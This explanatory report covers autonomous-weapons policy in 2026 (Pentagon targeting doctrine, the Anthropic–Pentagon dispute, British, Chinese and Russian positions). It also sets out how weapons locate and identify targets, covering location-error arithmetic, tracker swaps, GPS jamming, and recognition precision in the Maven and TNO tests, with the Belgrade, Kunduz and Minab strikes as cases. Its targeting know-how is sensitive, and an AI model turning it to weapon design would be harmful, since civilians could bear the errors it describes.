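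The Pentagon had not published a new directive by late September, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 'AI 무기 안전장치'…유엔 자율무기 규제 '후퇴' 논란*, a South Korean article based on a Washington Post report of 26 September. The January 2023 directive is therefore the latest public version, and no published text shows whether the revision changes the rules on target selection. Congress may learn sooner, because the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

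*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for widening the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system so that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike counts as a weapon system in its own right. This would close much of the gap left by excluding non-weapons, but it would also bring in far more software. The Pentagon would have to decide when a tool that ranks possible targets for analysts becomes part of a weapon.

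The Pentagon is reorganising to field autonomous weapons faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. A memo of 30 November sets a target of initial operational capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack, but did not announce it. The document is unclassified but not public, so this account relies on a June report, carried by NDTV, from Bloomberg News, which reviewed the document. A new chapter on the future contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare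 and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

If those actions include weapon release, the operator would veto shots instead of approving them, so inaction would no longer prevent a shot. It is unclear from the published extracts whether they do, because an AI system could also initiate an action by moving a camera or proposing a target. The reference to completely autonomous systems is harder to interpret as excluding weapon release, but it describes a possible future need and does not authorise any particular weapon.

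The doctrine also warns forces against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tools they use.

The revision includes new material on reducing civilian harm. Weeks before its approval, the Pentagon had announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. Bloomberg could not establish whether the revision reflected lessons from the war in Iran. Several targeting experts hoped that more AI would help prevent such errors, for example by automatically checking proposed targets against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. This would add a check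 before release without giving AI the decision to fire.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". The second statement can be accurate only if "AI technologies" excludes older automation such as Phalanx and Patriot's auto-fire mode, which can engage targets without a person approving each shot. Even then, it describes present practice, while the disputed passages of the doctrine concern the future.

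### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon also fell out with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, over autonomous weapons. Anthropic supplied AI tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, and US forces used them in operations against Iran. According to Segye Ilbo, The Washington Post reported that the military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war. Proposing targets for people to consider is decision support, and the dispute was about uses that go beyond it.

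Anthropic insisted that the technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force, according to the Bloomberg report in NDTV. Better test results could eventually resolve the objection about reliability, but they would not satisfy the demand for a final human decision. That demand goes further than Directive 3000.09, which allows a weapon to select and engage targets without such a decision.

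In the White House memorandum, which does not name Anthropic, the administration argues against letting suppliers limit military use. It reasons that soldiers depend on these systems, so no company should be able to prevent their use, disable them or materially alter them without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also criticises reliance on single vendors and places accountability with commanders and elected leaders. It directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, with waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring read this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

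The concern about suppliers is strongest where a company could switch off a system during a battle. It is weaker when both sides agree on a restriction before anyone fields the system, because commanders can then plan around it. The memorandum does not distinguish between these cases. It directs agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can prevent the use of a system that forces depend on. The two sides disagree about who should judge whether a model is reliable enough to select targets. Anthropic knows more about how its models fail, while the Pentagon knows the mission and is responsible for the attack. The judgment requires both kinds of knowledge, and a contract dispute is a poor way to combine them.

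### Britain, China and Russia

British policy, like American policy, relies on a deliberately flexible phrase. The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) commits the government to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement" throughout a system's life. This means qualified people exercise judgement at many points to direct or limit what the system does. They can do so before use through testing and training, during use by setting parameters and monitoring performance, and afterwards through investigations and software updates. The ministry's examples suggest that a fight at sea or high-speed air defence might warrant more autonomy than a complex urban environment.

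The British government refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee had proposed one and argued that meaningful policy was difficult without it. Ministers feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which might cover systems whose autonomous functions British forces never used. The refusal gives Britain more flexibility but makes it harder for Parliament to establish which weapons the policy covers.

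In mid-2026 British defence officials were considering lifting requirements that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, told the newspaper that it must be possible to take the human out of the process when necessary, because adversaries would not observe the same limits. He also maintained that this did not contradict official policy, according to in.gr's *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the interview. His claim fits the published wording, which requires context-appropriate human involvement but does not require a person to choose every target. Britain could therefore permit much more autonomy without changing that wording.

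The wording was still in place in December, when the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that human involvement must be part of using any weapon that detects, selects and engages targets, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. But Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, observed in October that the new government had "doubled down" on its ambitions for military AI. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticised the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. That failure matters especially for this policy because officials need to know in which contexts their weapons have hit the wrong people before they can match human involvement to the context.

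China's stated position is stricter in principle but covers very little. In a 2018 paper for the UN expert group, it described the weapons of concern by five characteristics: they are lethal, have no human involvement throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In a 2022 paper, it distinguished such unacceptable systems from acceptable ones, which people can suspend at any time. The launcher munition would fall outside the 2018 description even if its operator could not recall it, because it attacks only vehicles that match a profile and so does not kill regardless of target. Without a recall link, it would not count as acceptable under the 2022 distinction, but it would not necessarily be unacceptable either.

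Anonymous sources told the Washington Post that Russian and American diplomats had led last-minute changes to the UN expert group's text, according to Segye Ilbo. The changes removed language on predictable and reliable operation, a duty to consider ethics, and a requirement that a human review AI-chosen targets before an attack. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions. The Post noted that the deleted provisions resembled those in the existing US directive, but the resemblance is only partial on human review. Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment over the use of force but does not require a person to review each target before the weapon fires.

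## How is a target's location confirmed?

Military rules require reasonable certainty about a target but don't define it numerically. Location is easier to quantify than most of what an attacker has to know, because engineers can survey a test target, compare its true position with the one a drone or soldier reports, and repeat the trial hundreds of times. The accuracy required of a reported position depends on how the weapon finds its target.

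### Coordinates and objects

Some weapons fly to coordinates. The American JDAM, an ordinary bomb with a guidance kit, steers by satellite and inertial navigation to a latitude, longitude and height. The basic version has no sensor to detect the target, so if a launcher drives away, the bomb still hits the place it left. The coordinates must also be in the reference system the weapon uses, because an older local map can place a crossroads more than 100 metres from its satellite-navigation coordinates. A 10-metre error in the target's height moves the impact by 10 metres if the bomb descends at 45 degrees, and by 17 metres if it descends at 30 degrees.

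Other weapons search for an object, and the location they need is its direction and distance from the munition. Coordinates only have to bring the munition close enough for its sensors to find the target. If the sensors cover a patch of ground 400 metres across, the munition can still find the target despite a 60-metre error, provided that nothing else in the patch resembles it. A searching weapon therefore tolerates worse coordinates but depends much more on recognising the object.

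The launcher munition searches for its target, but it still needs coordinates to tell whether a vehicle is inside its box. In the earlier example, it also switched to stored coordinates when smoke hid the launcher.

### Target location error

A drone usually locates a vehicle by combining its own position, the direction of its camera and its distance from the vehicle, measured by laser. Errors in each measurement contribute to the target location error. At a range of 5 km, an error of half a degree in the camera's direction shifts the estimated location by 44 metres. For buildings and other fixed targets, analysts can often get a more accurate location by finding the same point in carefully surveyed satellite images.

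Staff in the field can't know the error of a single location report without already knowing the target's true position, so they quote a radius that should contain a given share of reports. Circular error probable (CEP) is the radius that contains half of them, and CE90 is the radius that contains 90 per cent. US doctrine on close air support sorts reports into six categories by CE90, from 6 metres or less to more than 305 metres.

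Both measures follow from a simple model. Suppose the east-west and north-south errors are independent, average zero, and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *s*. The share of reports within a distance *r* of the target is then

P(r) = 1 − exp(−r² / 2s²)

Setting P to 0.5 gives r = s√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18s, and setting it to 0.9 gives r = s√(2 ln 10), or about 2.15s. The same equipment therefore looks nearly twice as accurate when its error is quoted at 50 per cent rather than 90 per cent.

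The weapon's guidance error adds to the error in the target's location. If the two are independent, with standard deviations of 3 metres for guidance and 5 metres for location, the combined standard deviation is √(9 + 25), or 5.8 metres, and 90 per cent of impacts fall within about 12.5 metres of the target. Cutting the location error to 3 metres would reduce that radius to 9.1 metres, whereas perfect guidance would reduce it only to 10.7 metres.

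With errors of this size, the chance of a 60-metre miss is practically zero. The munition in the smoke dived on coordinates that were 60 metres off, probably because of a mistake that the model leaves out, such as a wrong map reference or an old position. The model assumes that errors scatter around the true target, but if staff have measured the wrong building, the impacts will cluster just as tightly around that one.

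### Old positions

These figures apply only to a single moment. A truck moving at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, leaves the 12.5-metre radius in just over a second. After 30 seconds on a straight road it is 300 metres away, so it matters little whether the original report was accurate to 5 metres or to 1.

Software can predict where the truck will be from its speed and direction, but drivers brake and turn. If the sensors lose the truck for 30 seconds and it cannot exceed 10 metres per second, it could be anywhere within 300 metres of its last known position. The munition's box holds 200 civilian trucks in 100 square kilometres. If they are scattered at random, there is about a 43 per cent chance that at least one is within those 300 metres, in which case the position may match two trucks. For a fresh position, with a radius of 12.5 metres, the chance is about 0.1 per cent. Traffic bunches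 on roads, so the risk of confusion is higher there.

### Continuous tracking and swapped tracks

Systems usually confirm a target's location by continuing to track it. Tracking software takes a new detection perhaps once a second. It predicts where the target will appear next, looks for a detection within a region around that prediction (the "gate"), and uses that detection to correct its estimate of the target's position and speed. When trees or smoke block the view, the software keeps predicting without corrections and the gate widens.

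The software can confuse two vehicles that enter the same gate. If the launcher queues behind a civilian truck at a junction and both drive off together, the software may attach the truck's detections to the launcher's track and follow the truck from then on. The position data may not reveal the swap, because the detections are recent, the path is smooth and the location error is small. Vehicles that pass in opposite directions are easier to separate, since the software can also compare their speeds and headings.

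If there is a 95 per cent probability that the munition is tracking the launcher, and the munition then loses all ability to distinguish the launcher from the truck, that probability falls to about 48 per cent. Even a 2 per cent risk of a swap at each encounter gives about a 33 per cent chance of at least one swap over 20 encounters.

Better trackers keep several possible pairings of detections with vehicles until later detections favour one, and they compare shape or heat as well as position. This helps less when the vehicles look alike from above. After an ambiguous encounter, the safe course is to drop the label "launcher" and identify the vehicle again.

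### Losing satellite navigation

A munition also has to determine its own position. Satellite navigation signals are so faint at the ground that a modest transmitter can drown them out (jamming). A more elaborate transmitter can imitate the signals and give the receiver a false position (spoofing). The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that, according to Ukrainian assessments, Russian jamming had cut the success rate of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, to below 10 per cent.

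Without satellite navigation signals, a munition can fall back on inertial navigation, which calculates its movement from measured accelerations and turns. Small sensor errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error *b* shifts the calculated position by ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is a thousandth of gravitational acceleration, the shift is about 18 metres after one minute and 440 metres after five.

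The munition calculates a target's position by adding the measured direction and distance to its estimate of its own position, so any error in that estimate shifts the target's calculated position by the same amount. If the munition is 100 metres east of where its navigation system places it, it will place every launcher it detects 100 metres too far west.

A munition that loses satellite navigation can misjudge its own position and still hit a launcher, because a sensor locked on to the vehicle steers by relative direction, which does not depend on the munition's coordinates. The position error also cancels if the munition returns to a point that it measured itself, as long as its navigation has not drifted further in the meantime. The error does not cancel when the munition uses coordinates from another aircraft or compares a location with a map. Its checks on authority and protected places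 can therefore fail even when its aim is accurate. For example, it could hit the launcher after wrongly calculating that the launcher was inside the authorised area, or that the nearest hospital was 400 metres away.

Receivers can usually detect jamming because the signal disappears. Spoofing is harder to detect because the receiver keeps reporting a position with a small stated error. Designers can have the munition compare that position with its inertial estimate, or with the terrain and landmarks below, and treat a large disagreement as a loss of position.

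### The embassy in Belgrade, 1999

Even a perfectly accurate position identifies only a place, not what is there. In three US strikes over 27 years, munitions hit an embassy, a hospital and a school, which were the buildings people had aimed them at.

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to the official US explanation, presented in Beijing that June by Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering, and CIA director George Tenet's testimony to Congress in July, the CIA had meant to attack the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency a few hundred metres away. Its officers had the street address but not the coordinates, so they estimated the position from the numbering of buildings on a parallel street. Soldiers use similar methods to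 find their way on foot, but the results are too rough for aiming bombs.

Later reviews should have caught the mistake but failed because the databases that staff consulted did not show the embassy at the address it had moved to in 1996. Repeating a check adds very little when every reviewer relies on the same out-of-date records. One intelligence officer doubted the target and raised his concerns by telephone, but the strike went ahead.

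Someone's mapping error led to the choice of building. Automation played no part in that choice and only made the delivery accurate enough for a direct hit. China did not accept that the bombing was an accident.

### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières ran in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US Central Command, which directed American forces in Afghanistan at the time, published its investigation in April 2016.

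The intended target was a government building that the Taliban had captured, roughly 400 metres from the hospital, and the crew had its correct coordinates. But the crew had moved far from their planned orbit because they believed someone had fired a missile at them. When they entered the coordinates from that distance, the aircraft's sensors pointed at an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched the description they had heard over the radio, and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its orbit, the same coordinates pointed the sensors at the correct building, but the crew kept the hospital as their target.

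MSF had sent the hospital's coordinates to US forces, who had put the hospital on their no-strike list. The crew had taken off in a hurry without that list. About a minute before firing, they radioed the coordinates of the building they were about to attack to a headquarters that had the list, but nobody there noticed the match.

The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war, but had not committed a war crime because they did not know they were attacking a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative or disciplinary penalties. MSF called for an independent inquiry.

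No software selected the hospital in Kunduz. The aircraft's automatic pointing was wrong at first, so the crew reasonably distrusted it, but they continued to distrust it after it had become accurate. Automation might have prevented the attack, because the headquarters had both the coordinates and a no-strike list, and a computer can compare the two instantly. Misidentification of buildings and people was common in that war. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, attributes to it about half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan.

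### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. The school's land had once been part of a neighbouring naval compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

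The United States has published no findings on the cause of the Iranian school strike. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command. By mid-October the report had been nearly complete for months. Senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. Both chambers of Congress had drafted provisions to force the report's release. On 22 November the Russian news site 72news.ru, citing The Atlantic, reported that the causes were still undisclosed.

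The only published findings from an official body are in the 17 September report of the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or spillover from strikes on the compound. Amnesty International had separately found that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 structures in the compound.

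The mission also found that US forces had neither updated their targeting databases nor confirmed that the building was a military objective. The school had murals, signs and playgrounds, and since 2016 it had operated behind a wall that separated it from the compound. The mission said the failure "went beyond mere negligence", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, and considered the attack reckless, indiscriminate and a war crime.

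These findings carry weight, but they did not come from a court, and the mission's standard of proof was "reasonable grounds to believe". *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it appears to have worked without American records. The evidence that the building was visibly a school is strong, but recklessness is harder to establish from outside because it depends on what the people who approved the strike knew. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

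Explanations of how the error happened inside the US military come from the press. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg anonymously that analysts had correctly identified the site as military years earlier, but nobody had reclassified it, even though new construction had been visible in satellite images for almost a decade. They said one analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

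If this account is right, the coordinates were accurate but the description attached to them was years out of date. This problem can be missed when a database stores only one date per entry, because someone may recheck a building's position without rechecking its use. A more precise missile would not have helped, and neither would one that compared the view below with a recent stored picture of the building, because the two would have matched.

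Time and staff were also short. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At that scale, an error rate of one record in a thousand would produce at least one wrong target on average. The officials said that cuts had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that no such specialist had reviewed the site. They could not say whether a reviewer would have noticed the problem. Such reviews include mapping the civilians around a target. CNA describes a related practice in Afghanistan after 2009, in which forces watched an area before an operation to learn its normal civilian activity. It found that this and other precautions reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to missions. Watching the Minab site for a few days would probably have shown children arriving.

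Automation appears to have played a larger part here than in Belgrade or Kunduz, but in the targeting software rather than the missiles. A Tomahawk flies to an aim point that people assign, and no published evidence suggests that these two selected the school autonomously. The software, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders. According to the officials cited in the Los Angeles Times, the school went into Maven with its old military label and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. Maven helped to cut hours of work on target lists to minutes. Some Central Command staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they expected this.

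Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. Both accounts could be true, because software that meets its specification can still contribute to an error if its users assume it performs a check that isn't in the specification.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. It has caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work, but no published test shows how many it misses. The function can only find changes recorded in data it can access, and the analyst's 2019 note was in a separate system.

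## How does a machine identify a target, and how often is it wrong?

A munition that searches for its own targets uses sensor data to classify what it finds, often within seconds. It can locate an object accurately and still misidentify it. Its error rate depends on the sensor, the software, and how many other things in the area resemble the target.

### From "something" to "an enemy launcher"

Engineers divide this work into three steps. Detection means finding something that stands out from the background. Classification means assigning it to a type, such as vehicle, truck or missile launcher. Identification means establishing the exact model, the individual object or the side it belongs to. Armed forces use these terms differently, but each step needs more information than the one before.

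In the 1950s John Johnson, who worked on night vision for the US Army, measured how much detail human observers needed to pick out a target. Converted to pixels, his results mean that for an even chance of success, an observer needs roughly 2 pixels across the target's narrower side to detect it, 8 to recognise its type and 13 to identify the model. Suppose a munition's software processes images 640 pixels wide, a common size, and each image covers a strip of ground 400 metres wide. A launcher 3 metres wide is then about 5 pixels across. By Johnson's figures, the munition could detect the launcher but would have to fly closer or zoom in to tell it from a truck.

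Higher-resolution images do not show which side owns a launcher. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed S-300 and Buk launchers, and a captured vehicle keeps its shape. Evidence of ownership usually comes from other sources, such as intelligence about the units in the area, radio traffic or the position of the front line. A commander may reasonably assume that every launcher deep inside enemy territory is hostile. Near a moving front that assumption can fail, and a munition that classifies launchers perfectly could destroy one belonging to its own side. It could also correctly identify an enemy launcher that an earlier strike has already wrecked.

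### Friend-or-foe replies

Modern military identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment encrypts both the radio question and the automatic reply, so a valid reply is strong evidence that the sender is friendly.

A missing transponder reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy than a valid reply is of a friend. A friendly aircraft's transponder may be broken, its crew may have switched it off or loaded the wrong codes, or the aircraft's own wing may block the signal. Suppose 50 friendly aircraft and one enemy are within range, and 4 per cent of the friendly aircraft fail to reply. On average, two friendly aircraft and one enemy don't reply, so an aircraft that doesn't reply is twice as likely to be a friend as an enemy.

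Crews with IFF equipment still shoot down their own side. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 jet from the carrier it was escorting and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found the incident entirely avoidable and blamed missteps, rushed training and failed equipment. The crew were also under strain. Hours earlier the carrier's strike group had launched its first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

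In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E jets, whose crews all survived. The Czech article *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky* (Aktuálně.cz) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have been responsible. Investigators were checking whether electronic identification had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the Americans' planned routes and whether the two sides could talk to each other. Known flight routes or working communications can reveal a friendly aircraft whose transponder is silent.

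For the launcher munition, a missing reply is no evidence at all, since civilian trucks do not carry military transponders.

### Radar and radio signatures

A munition of the Harpy type identifies a radar by comparing its transmissions with a library of hostile signals, using features such as frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. Few civilian objects transmit anything similar, so the munition should rarely mistake a truck for a radar. But crews can switch a radar off, change its settings or set up a cheap transmitter as a decoy. Several armies may also own the same model, so a match may not show whose radar it is. Many launchers rely on a radar mounted on another vehicle and may transmit nothing distinctive themselves.

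A munition can also carry its own radar and build a picture from the echoes. This works at night and through cloud, but the picture changes sharply with the viewing angle, and a large truck and a launcher can produce similar echoes. The turning blades of a jet engine leave a pattern in the echo that differs between engine types, which helps radar operators identify aircraft.

### Image recognition, step by step

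Most current image recognition relies on neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers. Developers start by collecting images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it. VisDrone, a public collection of drone footage from Chinese towns and suburbs, contains about 2.5 million such labels, according to *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026).

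Training adjusts the network's weights until its boxes and labels match the human ones as closely as possible. The network learns to use whatever features separate the labelled examples. For launchers, these might be the launch tubes or the muddy fields where most of the photographed launchers happened to be parked.

In use, the network processes a new image and returns boxes, each with a label and a score, usually between 0 and 1. If the score for "launcher" exceeds a threshold set by the designers or operators, the munition makes a declaration and treats the object as a launcher from then on. At a threshold of 0.8, a vehicle that scores 0.81 counts as a launcher and one that scores 0.79 does not, even if the only difference is a shadow.

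The detection rate is the share of real launchers that the system declares to be launchers. The false-alarm rate is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly declares to be launchers. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also causes the system to miss more launchers. Neither rate gives the precision, which is the probability that a declared launcher really is one. Precision matters most to people driving other vehicles through the search area.

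### Why good rates can give bad results

Suppose the munition has a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent. If it examines each of the 4 launchers and 200 trucks once, it will on average correctly identify 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 launchers and mistake 200 × 0.02 = 4.0 trucks for launchers. Its precision is 3.8 / 7.8, or 49 per cent, so a vehicle it declares to be a launcher is slightly more likely to be a truck than a launcher.

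In general, for *L* launchers, *T* trucks, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = *Ld* / (*Ld* + *Tf*)

The result depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of launchers among all the vehicles. In a trial with equal numbers of launchers and trucks, the same munition would be right 98 per cent of the time. A manufacturer could therefore report that figure honestly, and a commander who used the munition in farming country could still find that half of its declarations were wrong.

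### How much a second sensor adds

One remedy is to require agreement between two sensors, such as an ordinary camera and a thermal one. In the table, the second sensor is assumed to have the same rates as the first, and the munition is assumed to declare a target only if both agree.

| Sensors | Launchers correctly declared | Trucks wrongly declared | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 3.8 | 4.0 | 49% |
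| Two, with independent errors | 3.61 | 0.08 | 98% |
| Two, with half of the first sensor's false alarms recurring on the second | 3.61 | 2.0 | 64% |

If the two sensors' errors are independent, a truck that the first mistakes for a launcher is no more likely than any other truck to be mistaken for one by the second. The second sensor then removes 98 per cent of the false alarms. If it instead repeats half of them, it removes only the other half. To reach 90 per cent precision in this box, the designers would have to keep the repeated share to about one in ten or less.

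Two cameras are unlikely to be fully independent. The truck with the folded crane has the same outline in visible light and in heat, fog degrades both images, and developers may have trained both networks on the same vehicles. Successive images from one camera are even less independent, so a munition may gain little accuracy by waiting for three matches in a row on the same truck.

A radio-signal detector would make different mistakes from an image detector, since a crane does not transmit like an air-defence radar. But a munition that required both a radio match and an image match would miss every launcher that was not transmitting. Armed forces apply a similar principle to intelligence. Sari notes, for example, that Danish guidance calls for several types of information about a target, preferably independent ones.

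Engineers have to test both sensors on the same trucks to find out how often an error by one recurs in the other, because separate test reports for each sensor do not contain that information.

### Project Maven's published accuracy

The most widely quoted figures for military image recognition are old and come from Project Maven. A week after its first combat trials began in late 2017, the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Later they found that it sometimes helped, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

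The two accounts may be compatible, because "accuracy" can mean several things, including the share of targets a weapon finds and the share of its identifications that are correct. The launcher munition finds 95 per cent of launchers, but just over half of the objects it identifies as launchers are something else.

By 2024 the Maven software was still well behind people at identifying targets. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article relaying figures from Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the same 60 and 84 per cent for objects in general and attributes the human score to analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. These look like detection rates. Neither source gives a false-alarm rate,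 which is needed to calculate how many of the "tanks" Maven found were something else.

In the tests behind the 2024 figures, the software did worse than people, although a senior member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". His claim has some support from an early raid, in which an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. People and software make different mistakes, so their separate average scores do not show how well they would do together.

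Maven now takes in more than 179 data feeds, and adding large language models raised its capacity from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media (2026), which gives no accuracy figure. The 60 per cent figure therefore describes an earlier version of Maven. At the same error rate, a fivefold increase in output would produce five times as many errors.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

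More recent research describes its test conditions better. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch organisation TNO, tested networks that learn from captioned internet pictures and can then match a new picture to a list of names. The list contained 18 types of military vehicle, including the T-72 tank and the German Boxer. On clear photographs, the networks chose the right name between 31 and 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for guessing. The largest network did best.

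Even the 88.5 per cent result came from a fairly easy test, because every picture contained one of the 18 types. The test therefore could not measure how often the software would mistake a civilian vehicle, such as a combine harvester, for a military one. Both sides in Ukraine use several of the types, including the T-72 and the BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicle, so identifying the type correctly would not establish which side a vehicle belonged to.

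Liezenga and colleagues, who work at TNO, the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB and several arms companies, tested eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames of military and civilian vehicles and people. The footage, filmed in France and Norway, included snow, rain, trees and very small targets. It had never been public, so no developer could have trained on it.

The detectors were scored by average precision (AP), on which a perfect detector scores 100 per cent. To calculate it, software ranks a detector's boxes by confidence score and averages the precision, the share of boxes that are correct, as the score threshold falls and the detector finds more of the real objects. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps the human-drawn box closely enough. In the easier version of the measure, the overlap must be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The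 best detector scored 29.3 per cent on this version. On a stricter version, which averages results over tighter overlap requirements, no detector reached 10 per cent for small objects filmed from the air.

AP depends partly on how accurately a detector draws boxes around vehicles, so a score of 29.3 per cent does not mean that it found 29 per cent of them. Some points were lost because boxes left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter to an attacker. The detectors also dated from 2020 to 2024 and had no military training data, which the researchers concluded remains crucial. Systems that armed forces train on their own footage should do better. But the test merged tanks, trucks and cars into one class called "vehicle", so it covered only the first step towards identification, and the detectors performed poorly even at that step.

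No independently measured recognition rate from Ukraine appears to be public for either year. Videos of drones hitting tanks can't be used to calculate one, because they leave out the tanks the drones missed and the tractors they attacked by mistake. Kraus mentions that the 18th Airborne Corps once sent Ukraine 267 possible targets in a single day with Maven's help, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many were correct.

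### Weather, viewing angle, concealment and new equipment

Snow and rain hinder recognition networks more than their effect on human eyesight might suggest. Van Woerden and colleagues covered parts of vehicle pictures with grey shapes. One network identified 81 per cent of the clear pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell by 22 percentage points when solid bars hid about 80 per cent of the picture, and by 60 points when simulated rain streaks hid the same area. Bars leave whole pieces of the vehicle intact, such as a wheel or a turret, whereas scattered streaks break up every part of it. Another network began to rely partly on the background when rain covered just 20 per cent of the picture.

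Extra training on the 18 vehicles helped far less in snow than on clear pictures. It raised one network's accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88 per cent, but the network's average accuracy across all levels of snow rose only from about 30 to 32 per cent. These snow figures are calculated from the researchers' measure of robustness, which is average accuracy in snow divided by accuracy on clear pictures, and which fell from 54 to 36 per cent. A buyer who saw only the results on clear pictures would expect a much larger improvement in snow than the training produced.

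Viewing angle matters because a launcher seen from above shares few features with one photographed from the roadside. When Liezenga and colleagues gave their best detector extra training on VisDrone's aerial footage, its average precision rose from 18.7 to 25.8 per cent on aerial video and fell from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent on ground video. All the aerial video came from France and all the ground video from Norway, so the difference between the two views may partly reflect location and weather.

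Landmine detection has a similar problem with unfamiliar places. *SULAND v2* (2026) compares detectors that look for landmines from drones and ground vehicles. The ranking of the detectors changed between familiar and unfamiliar scenes, and larger networks did not consistently hold up better. Comparing detectors on familiar terrain could therefore lead an army to choose the wrong one.

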